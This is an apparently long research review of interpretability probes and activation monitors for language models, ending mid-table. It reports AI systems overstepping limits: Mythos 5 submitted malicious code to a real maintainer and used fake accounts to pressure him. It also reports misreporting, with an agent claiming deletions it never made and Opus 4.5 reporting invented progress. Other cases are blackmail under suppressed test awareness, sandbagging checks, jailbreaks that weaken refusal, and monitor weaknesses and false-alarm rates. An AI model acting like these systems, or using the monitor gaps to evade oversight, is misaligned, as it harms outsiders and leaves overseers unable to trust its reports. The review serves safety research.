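The J-lens lists words that a model is disposed to output, so it can show how the model reacts to a message before the model answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a base model with its post-trained version. After post-training, words that express an assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appear in the J-space while the model is processing the user's message.

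The comparison leaves open whether the base model recognises a dangerous request. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so in the middle of a user's message it predicts the user's next words, which are unlikely to comment on the danger. Post-training may only have led the model to express an assessment it was already making. Probes for harm, trained separately on the base and post-trained models, could test this.

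In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, and the J-lens showed words that identified them as a prompt injection, which is instructions to a model hidden in material it is only supposed to read. An assistant that searches the web has to decide which instructions to follow, so recognizing an injection is useful for the task even if nobody requests it. The example is also a single prompt, and it doesn't show how often the same words would appear for harmless search results.

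### Recognising harm and preparing to refuse

A signal that appears when a model reads a harmful request could be an assessment of the request or the start of a refusal. The two are hard to tell apart because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, which is another case of label aliasing.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by including harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the reply, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

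Steering experiments supported the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless requests as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' assessment of whether the request was harmful. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact, so a model can comply with a request that its activations still represent as harmful.

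This is good evidence that models assess harm as well as preparing refusals, but not that they assess harm when it is irrelevant, because harm is relevant to deciding whether to help, which is part of an assistant's job. A better test would be asking a model only to check the spelling in a harmful passage. This would also separate harmful text from harmful requests, since a novelist may have good reasons for wanting a threatening letter proofread.

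The user's intent is harder to isolate. A tenant and a burglar could ask the same question about the lock, and none of these experiments kept a request fixed while varying the purpose behind it. A researcher could do this by placing different hints about the purpose earlier in the conversation. The hints would have to be indirect, or a probe might only detect what the user had said.

### An attack that the model itself called harmful

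A model that can recognise harm may still cause it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Mythos 5 was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general release models.

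In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not part of the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In August, the institute was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

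Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. They started from the model's summary of its work just as it was about to submit the code, and edited the summary in up to 16 places to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated results for its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the attack.

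After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. The result depended somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions in three models, including Mythos 5.

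A model therefore doesn't always act on the judgment it gives when asked. But the experiment can't show whether Mythos 5 had made that judgment while it was attacking, because the only evidence is its behaviour, written reasoning and answers.

The question itself may have prompted the assessment. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In a larger set of simulated exercises from the same investigation, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards about the exercise's purpose, it identified one in 45% of its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a follow-up question lets a model combine clues it had not put together earlier.

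Alternatively, Mythos 5 may have registered the harm and carried on, or it may have persuaded itself that the maintainer was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues favour a version of the last explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human using a coding assistant might well have one too. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

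Asked the same questions after every turn of its attack, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not seem to explain the change. In 18 of 25 runs, another model, which saw the results of Mythos 5's actions but not its reasoning, judged that those results suggested the maintainer was real. An answer from the start of an attack is therefore a poor guide to what the model would say, or what it represents, 30 turns later.

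### What activations would have to show

The design that Järviniemi and colleagues used would also suit a study of activations. The model can continue its task in one run and answer a question in another, with both runs starting from the same text, so the question cannot have affected the activations on that text. A probe for harm to a real outsider could read activations at the end of the summary, at each step of the attack and just before an answer.

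- If the signal appeared only after the question, the question probably produced the assessment.
- If it was present in the summary and throughout the attack, the model had the assessment and acted against it.
- If it was strong at first and faded during the attack, this would fit motivated reasoning.

A missing signal could also mean that the probe reads the wrong direction.

Training such a probe would be difficult. If it were trained on attacks and ordinary programming, it might detect any attack, including legitimate ones on simulated targets in a hacking exercise. The training examples would have to include similar attacks on simulated targets, on real people who had agreed to take part and on real outsiders. The model would have to stop in some examples and continue in others, so that the probe could not simply detect a coming refusal. Some examples should leave the model to infer the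 target's status, because the edited summaries often state it outright.

NLA descriptions could help establish the timing, as they did when Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator's output and reported its own answer as the tool's result. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

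Even a clear harm signal during the attack would not show that the model was using it. Researchers could test this by strengthening the signal through steering and counting how often the model stopped. If it stopped more often, the signal could influence the decision but had been too weak to prevent the attack. If it stopped no more often than before, the signal probably had little influence on the decision.

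Training may strengthen the link between what a model says on reflection and what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in its J-space, and suppressing them largely undid the improvement. It is unclear whether this training would work during a long hacking exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment training carries over less well to such exercises than to direct questions.

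## Can a monitor rely on assessments that no one requested?

To stop an attack like the one by Mythos 5, a developer needs a warning while the attack is under way. An activation monitor can provide one without anyone asking the model a question. It runs a probe on activations that the model computes anyway and raises an alarm when the probe's score is high enough. Anthropic and Google already use such monitors against people who want help with weapons or hacking. Monitors for deception are less mature. Some are very good at ranking deceptive cases above honest ones, but if deception is rare, most of their alarms will still be false.

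### From activations to an alarm

To build a monitor from a probe, a developer must choose which activations the probe reads, how to combine its scores, and how high the combined score must be to raise an alarm.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read every token of the user's prompt at one middle layer of the model. The Anthropic probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also read Claude's reply as it is written, so they can stop a harmful answer partway through. They join the activations from all layers into one list, because probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

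Both kinds of probe take almost no compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

The probe produces a score for every token, and the monitor has to turn these scores into one decision. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and a ten-token request for malware scores 5 per token while everything else scores −2. The average is −1.93, almost the same as it would be without the request. Taking the highest score would catch the request, but would also raise an alarm whenever a single harmless token happened to score 5. A compromise is to average every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. The malware request then scores 5, while a single harmless token that scores 5 among tokens that score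 −2 gives only −1.3.

Kramár and colleagues found the same trade-off on very long prompts, which they made by adding whole code repositories to short requests. None of these probes had been trained on long prompts.

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with weights learned from data | 87.9% | 0.0% |
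| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probe in the first row is linear, while the others first pass each activation through a small neural network, so the rows differ in more than how they combine scores.

A monitor that follows a reply as it appears can use a running average, which requires storing only one number. If *s*ₜ is the probe's score at token *t*, the running average is:

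$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

With *α* = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, one stray score of 4 raises the average to 2, and each following score of 0 halves it. Four scores of 4 in a row raise the average to 2, 3, 3.5 and then 3.75. A monitor with a threshold of 3.2 would flag the sustained signal but not the stray score.

Training such a probe raises a further problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless words, and only one of them turn harmful later. The activations on the shared opening are identical, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm there. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token's error a weight that depends on its smoothed score *z*ₜ:

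$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

With *τ* = 1, a token that scores 3 gets about 400 times the weight of a token that scores −3. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for rating the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but a large one for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. The large penalty is appropriate because one alarm is enough to block a reply.

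Developers set the threshold on example data. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probes at the threshold that would lead to refusing 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. A threshold is only reliable for text that resembles the examples used to set it. Truth readouts tend to drift over a conversation, so a threshold set on short chats may not hold in long ones.

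### False statements, lies and deception

People often call a deception probe a lie detector, but the name covers several targets. Suppose that a coding agent tells its user about the results of some software tests. These four invented cases come apart:

| What happened | Is the statement false? | Does the model represent it as false? | Does the model intend to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the log and wrote "All tests passed" | Yes | No | No |
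| The user asked for a story, and a character in it says "All tests passed" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent saw a failure and wrote "All tests passed" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent skipped a test it expected to fail and wrote "Every test I ran passed" | No | No | Yes |

A probe that perfectly detected what the model represents as false would flag the story and miss the last case. A user who wants to know whether the software works also cares about the first case, but a probe for lying should not flag it.

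Researchers differ in what they try to detect. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and explicitly excludes intent and misleading truths. A true statement can count as a knowing falsehood if the model mistakenly believes it is false. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) judges whether an agent's report misleads the user, given what the agent had observed by then, and makes no claim about intent.

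Detecting lies can be very different from detecting false statements. In a dataset by Ying and colleagues, a prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so the user expects a false statement and a true one counts as the lie. A probe trained on this dataset ranked ordinary true and false statements mostly backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

The middle column is the most relevant to unrequested assessment and the hardest to label, because someone has to establish what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the fact appears earlier in the conversation, the model states it without pressure to say otherwise, or the model could not have done well in training without believing it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that this is circular, because confirming that a model believes the opposite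 of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore only contain lies that some method can expose, and nobody knows how well a probe detects other lies.

### One probe for every kind of deception?

Much of the recent work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They told a model to be either honest or deceptive, gave it the beginning of a simple factual statement and trained a probe to tell which instruction it had received. The statements broke off before becoming true or false ("The blue whale is the"), so the probe had to rely on the effect of the instruction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as one where a model conceals insider trading.

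The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found an error in the code that set the threshold, and the corrected figure was 73.2%. A monitor's usefulness can therefore depend heavily on how its threshold is set, which is separate from what the model represents.

The training data also limits what the probe can be expected to detect, because its examples of deception are activations from a model that had been told to deceive. The probe can work as a monitor only if a model that deceives without instructions enters a similar state. The probe also sometimes flagged fiction and role play, which are more like instructed deception than like fraud.

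Natarajan and colleagues tested how much the design of such a probe matters. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the token positions 0.6%. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the instruction explained 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of particular lies. The instruction's large share is less surprising given that the instructions define the two classes the probe learns to separate. The figure for layers may understate their effect, since the researchers tried only three in Gemma.

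They then wrote new pairs of instructions, some aimed at particular kinds of deception such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure, and compared the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair of instructions | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each matched probe by its score on the same dataset they used to measure the gain. A fairer test split every dataset in two. The best of 16 probes on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the matches are partly real. But the name of a deception type was an unreliable guide to the right probe. On artificial datasets for 16 types, the probe written for a type beat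 the original probe for 12 of them and was among the three best for only 8.

Some scores are also low in absolute terms. On a dataset where models lie about known facts under pressure, the original probe ranked cases worse than chance (0.374), and the best matched probe reached only 0.697. In one example, the original probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The information was present, since probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. As with truth, the difficulty is finding a direction that still works on a new kind of case.

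Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers build a probe for the kind of deception that worries them most. A developer can do this for insider trading, but hardly for a form of deception that nobody has thought of. Their evidence against a universal probe also comes from simple probes, each trained on roughly 200 facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 labelled transcripts of 28 kinds and trained larger probes that combine several layers and many tokens. Performance on unfamiliar sabotage tasks was still improving when they ran out of data. Those probes read activations after a follow-up question, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a broad probe can gain much more than 0.032.

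### When deception is rare

Zhang and colleagues tested probes on agents doing everyday office tasks, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up an inbox. They put the agents under pressure, for example with a file that turned out to be empty or a notice from a supposed authority, and checked each report against what the agent had done. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible email threads.

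The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other trajectories, where a trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on one task. Yet at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 7 of the deceptive trajectories (18.9%), and at 2% it caught 21 (56.8%). At 5% it caught all 37. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no one would use, so it can be high even if the probe misses many deceptive trajectories at low false positive rates. The sample is also small, so a slightly different threshold could change the results a great deal.

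What these rates mean in practice depends on how common deception is. The share of alarms that are correct is:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\pi\, c}{\pi\, c + (1-\pi)\,f}$$

Here *π* is the share of trajectories that are deceptive, *c* is the share of deceptive trajectories that the monitor catches, and *f* is the false positive rate. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 trajectories are deceptive and that the false positive rates apply to whole trajectories.

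| False positive rate | Deceptive trajectories caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

At a 2% false positive rate, a reviewer would have to examine 2,055 trajectories to find 57 deceptive ones, and would still miss another 43. A stricter threshold doesn't help here, because it removes true cases faster than false alarms.

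Applying the 2% false positive rate to whole trajectories favors the monitor, because Zhang and colleagues set that rate per turn, and trajectories in their benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent from turn to turn, the chance of at least one in an honest 16-turn trajectory would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. The monitor would then raise some 27,600 false alarms, and only about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. False alarms probably cluster in certain trajectories, so the true rate per trajectory should lie between 2% and 28%.

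This probe also may not detect what the agent itself knew. Gemini wrote the tested trajectories, but its activations are not public, so the researchers gave the transcripts to a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model instead. The results therefore show that a model reading the transcript can register a mismatch between a report and the record, but not that Gemini registered it when writing the report.

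For half of the alarms in the illustration to be correct, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.06% while still catching 57 of the 100 cases. One way to reach that proportion of correct alarms is to check the probe's alarms with a second classifier that uses more compute. If the second classifier kept 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false alarms (invented figures), about 51 true cases and 20 false alarms would remain. This works only if the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

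### Probes that Anthropic and Google use

Anthropic protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a system of this kind, which detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange, and those that score above a threshold go to a second classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's.

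In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored live requests alongside the normal service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. An earlier Anthropic system, which relied on separate classifiers, had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The flag rate alone doesn't show how many of the refusals would have been correct.

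Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system. In some 198,000 attempts, they found one serious attack, meaning one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack succeeded on all eight. On an older collection of attacks, the probe's errors were less similar to the second classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors were to each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier works so well. On its own, the probe was about as hard to evade as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

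Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyberattacks in Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues report measurements from test sets, not live traffic. They compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
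| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe takes less than a ten-thousandth as much compute to run as a language model. In a two-stage version, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower error than either method alone, though the uncertainty in these comparisons is large. The result for attacks rewritten as stories is the most worrying, because people who send harmful requests have good reason to disguise them.

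Both systems read passively, without prompting the model to assess whether a request is harmful, so they are good evidence that passive reading can work at scale. But their task is easier than a deception monitor's, because the harm is in the text of the request or the reply, where a separate classifier can also find it. They also work whether the probe detects the model's own assessment or just wording that correlates with harm. A deception monitor has to detect that the model's statement contradicts its internal assessment, which the text may not reveal. There are also far fewer confirmed examples to train it on.

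### Reading passively or asking

A monitor can interrupt the model and ask, "Did you respond truthfully?" instead of reading passively. It can then use the model's answer or read the activations after the question.

In the context of evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons against asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested. The question may itself produce that assessment, and a deceptive model may not answer honestly.

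The main reason for asking is that it can strengthen the signal, as when the AUROC for the correctness of an answer rose from 0.741 to 0.812 after a request to judge it. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a method that also reduces the dependence on honesty, because the model never gets to choose its answer:

1. After each action by an agent, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"
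2. They fill in the reply "No." on the agent's behalf and record the probe's score for lying.
3. They replace the reply with "Yes." and record the score again.
4. The first score minus the second is the monitor's output.

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raises the score equally for either reply. Suppose one transcript scores 4.0 with "No." and 3.5 with "Yes.", and another scores 2.0 with "No." and −1.5 with "Yes." The first has the higher score for "No.", but the second is more suspicious because its two scores differ by 3.5, compared with 0.5 for the first.

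In tests where agents had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task, the strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agents' actions. The difference was much larger at a strict threshold. With a false positive rate of 1% per step, the best probe on a large Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did.

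The probes had an advantage in this comparison because the agent's activations could carry its secret instructions, whereas the text monitors saw neither its system prompt nor its reasoning. However, a probe that only detected the instructions would also have flagged the steps before the sabotage started, and flags on those steps counted as false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the 1% threshold on the test data, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. On the benchmark with longer episodes, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to keep false alarms down, which requires knowing roughly what to look for.

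Another test used models with hidden goals, all of which denied having them. The same denial was a lie from one model and honest from another, so the text alone could not distinguish them. For five of eight models, the probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. But comparing the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial worked equally well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. In this case the benefit came from asking the model, and reading its activations added little.

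Other studies are less encouraging. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four kinds of lie in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. A probe that read activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" had an average AUROC of 0.41, compared with 0.47 for a plain probe on the original reply. Both are below chance. When they trained and tested the probe on follow-up activations from the same dataset, the average was 0.93. The information was evidently readable after the question, but a probe trained on other lies couldn't detect it. The probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues may have transferred better because they were trained on a much larger and more varied set, made up mostly of follow-up questions and answers.

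Cooney and colleagues compared a plain probe with a follow-up probe, which was trained to read the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?". They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, where chance is 0.5. On lies that models told because a prompt led them to, the plain probe had a median of 0.85 and the follow-up probe 0.81. On models trained to lie, the medians were 0.52 and 0.65. Training can therefore weaken the signals a monitor depends on. The follow-up probe seems to have been more robust, but both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so the question did not improve the ranking of lies above honest replies. The question helped because a threshold set on ordinary conversations still worked to some extent.

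Asking also can't reveal a belief that the model doesn't hold at the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards one cloud provider but behave normally with free users. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of those to free users. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. A model that convinces itself of a convenient belief, as Mythos 5 may have done during its attack, could pass the probe for the same reason.

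| | Read passively | Ask and use the answer | Ask and read the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can show what the model had computed unasked | Yes | No | No |
| Depends on an honest answer | No | Yes | Less, if the monitor fills in the answer |
| Extra computation | Almost none | A question and answer at every check | A question at every check, with two possible answers |
| Main practical weakness | The signal may be faint or appear at only a few tokens | A deceptive model can deny everything | The result can depend on the wording, especially in small models |

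Asking a model for an assessment may produce that assessment, which matters for some purposes but not others. A monitor that only has to stop sabotage can use a judgment the model formed in response to a question. An investigator who wants to know whether the model understood, when it acted, that it was causing harm needs activations from before anyone asked. For routine monitoring, a developer could combine the two methods by reading activations passively all the time and asking only when the passive score is suspicious. The questions would then add little computation, but they could only catch cases in which the model's unrequested assessment was strong enough to be detected first.

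## Can these assessments expose or enable what developers meant to withhold?

Developers train models to refuse certain questions and test their behaviour before release. Information in a model's activations can undermine both. Someone who can read the activations may find an answer that the model declines to give. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason, in which case the test doesn't show what it would do in real use.

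### Answers that a model refuses to give

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) tests whether a model's activations still contain the answer to a question it refuses. The researchers asked three small open models for numbers that models often decline to state, such as a country's average IQ, the divorce rate in an occupation or the share of a politician's statements that are lies. Many of these numbers are ill-defined or impossible to measure reliably, and the researchers do not treat any of the models' answers as correct. The models refused 63% of the questions on average, and the researchers used jailbreaks to get answers anyway.

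Separately, they gave each model the words "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, an occupation, a politician or an invented person, and saved the activation at the last token. The prompt did not mention IQ or divorce. They then used a linear probe to predict the jailbroken answer from this activation. For the average IQ of a country, the predictions correlated with the models' answers at more than 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the answers. If the answers had a standard deviation of 10 points, the probe would typically be off by about 6.

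For occupations, most correlations in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model were around 0.7 and some exceeded 0.9. Correlations were lower in the two smaller models, though many still reached about 0.6. Probes also did worse on politicians and invented people. This would be expected if the probes read stored associations, because a model has none about invented people.

To see what a request adds, Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on activations from the jailbreak prompts, which ask for the number. The correlation usually rose by more than 0.1 with one type of jailbreak, while the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 with the other. They consider the improvement surprisingly small and conclude that much of the information is present before anyone asks for it. They also acknowledge that a model may partly make up its answer in response to a particular jailbreak, which would explain why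 activations from that jailbreak predict the answer better.

None of this shows that a model stores an average IQ for each country. The probe may combine information about wealth, region and schooling, which a model would be expected to represent when it reads a country's name. Comparing the probe with a prediction based only on those facts would show how much of its accuracy they don't explain.

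The information seems to survive the training that teaches models to refuse. Base models answer these questions without a jailbreak, so the researchers trained probes on the base models' activations and answers, then applied those probes to the assistant versions. For many attributes of countries and occupations, they predicted the assistant's jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the assistant. They often failed for politicians and invented people, where the probes trained on the assistant had also been weak.

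### Does the refused information influence other answers?

Shrivastava and Holtzman also had the models compare up to 15,000 pairs, for example by asking which of two occupations has the higher average IQ. They turned the choices into one score per occupation with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing *A* over *B* depends only on the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

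An occupation with a score of 2 would beat one with a score of 0 in 88% of comparisons. In the larger Gemma model, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.7 with these scores for two attributes of occupations, average IQ and the percentage of women. The researchers conclude that models use information they decline to state. They give the hypothetical example of a model that bases study advice on the intelligence it associates with a person's job.

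The evidence falls well short of that example. The comparisons covered the same attribute as the original question and needed a jailbreak. They show that the model was consistent between two ways of asking, but not that the information affects its advice on another matter. The researchers did not use steering, and they reported the best layer for each attribute. This model hardly withheld one of the two attributes, refusing only 10% of direct questions about the percentage of women, compared with 80% of those about IQ.

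### Who could exploit this?

A probe of this kind is close to useless to someone seeking dangerous instructions, because it returns one number or one yes-or-no answer, while a working procedure consists of many steps that depend on each other. Shrivastava and Holtzman studied only numerical attributes and did not test whether activations reveal how to carry out a harmful task. Training the probe also required the models' answers for a large set of examples, so anyone able to repeat the work has already got past the refusals. Natural language autoencoders return sentences instead of numbers, but they often invent details, which makes them unreliable for recovering a procedure.

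Limited access to activations further reduces the risk. People who use a commercial model through a website receive only text. Reading activations requires an open-weight model or internal access at the company that runs a closed one. Someone with the weights can usually weaken the model's refusals directly and get full answers, which is a far more serious threat than a probe.

Personal traits are a more realistic worry. A company that runs an open model could read guesses about a user's health or ethnicity from the activations, even if the assistant would refuse to state them. The company would need only a single number or label. Probes did poorly on individual people in this study, but the models were given only a name, and a user's messages contain much more information. Bazzani and Mossing's work on authors suggests that activations can contain more information about a writer than the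 model reports when asked.

### The same access in an auditor's hands

Training a model to withhold something often leaves it readable in the model's internal activity, which helps auditors find what the model conceals. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even for neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim.

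A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, its J-lens lists at the start of the reply contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while the comparison model's lists contained almost none. But these words were already common after the model had been trained on invented documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat widely. So they may reflect what a model has read about itself as much as what it will do.

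Auditors also look for sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to avoid the restrictions that a high score on dangerous skills would bring. If a model answers wrongly but a probe finds the right answer in its activations, the model may be hiding its ability. It may also be failing to use what it represents, as several base models did with negated statements in Laubrock's experiments, so the finding is a reason to investigate but not proof of sandbagging.

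Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, describes several checks for sandbagging. A grader model and then a researcher looked for signs of it in 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and found no explicit case. Anthropic also checked roughly 200 tasks for clear drops in score during training. It found eight, and for two it had no clear explanation beyond harmless variation. Anthropic took a preliminary look at the model's internals and found no sign of sandbagging on biology questions, but it warns that subtle, unstated sandbagging could easily escape checks like these.

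Written reasoning may become a weaker safeguard. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A model's activations can add evidence where the text is uninformative. In the card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that its analyses of the model's internals indicate that the model was aware that certain reckless or destructive actions were transgressive as it took them.

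### When the model can no longer tell that it is a test

A model can also act on an assessment that nobody requested. In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. "Fake" and "injection" appeared in the J-space. The model then ignored the results and reported invented research progress instead, without mentioning the results or its suspicion to the user.

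Recognizing a test matters more, because it can change the result that a release decision depends on. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a version of the blackmail scenario in which the model is an email assistant facing shutdown. While the model read the emails, words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival" appeared in the J-space, along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", at every token in the layers where the J-lens gives meaningful results. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

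The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180, or 7%. In most of the other runs, the model still declined on ethical grounds. With no attempts in 180 runs, the intact model's true rate is probably below 2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. But all six prompts are versions of one story, and the only reported comparison is with the intact model. Removing 30 unrelated words would have shown whether any change of this size has the same effect.

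Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a control of this kind for a similar experiment. Anthropic steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent awareness of a test. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and four from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The table shows results on three sets of tests that tempt a model to misbehave.

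| Test | Intact model states that it is a test | Misconduct, intact | Misconduct, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
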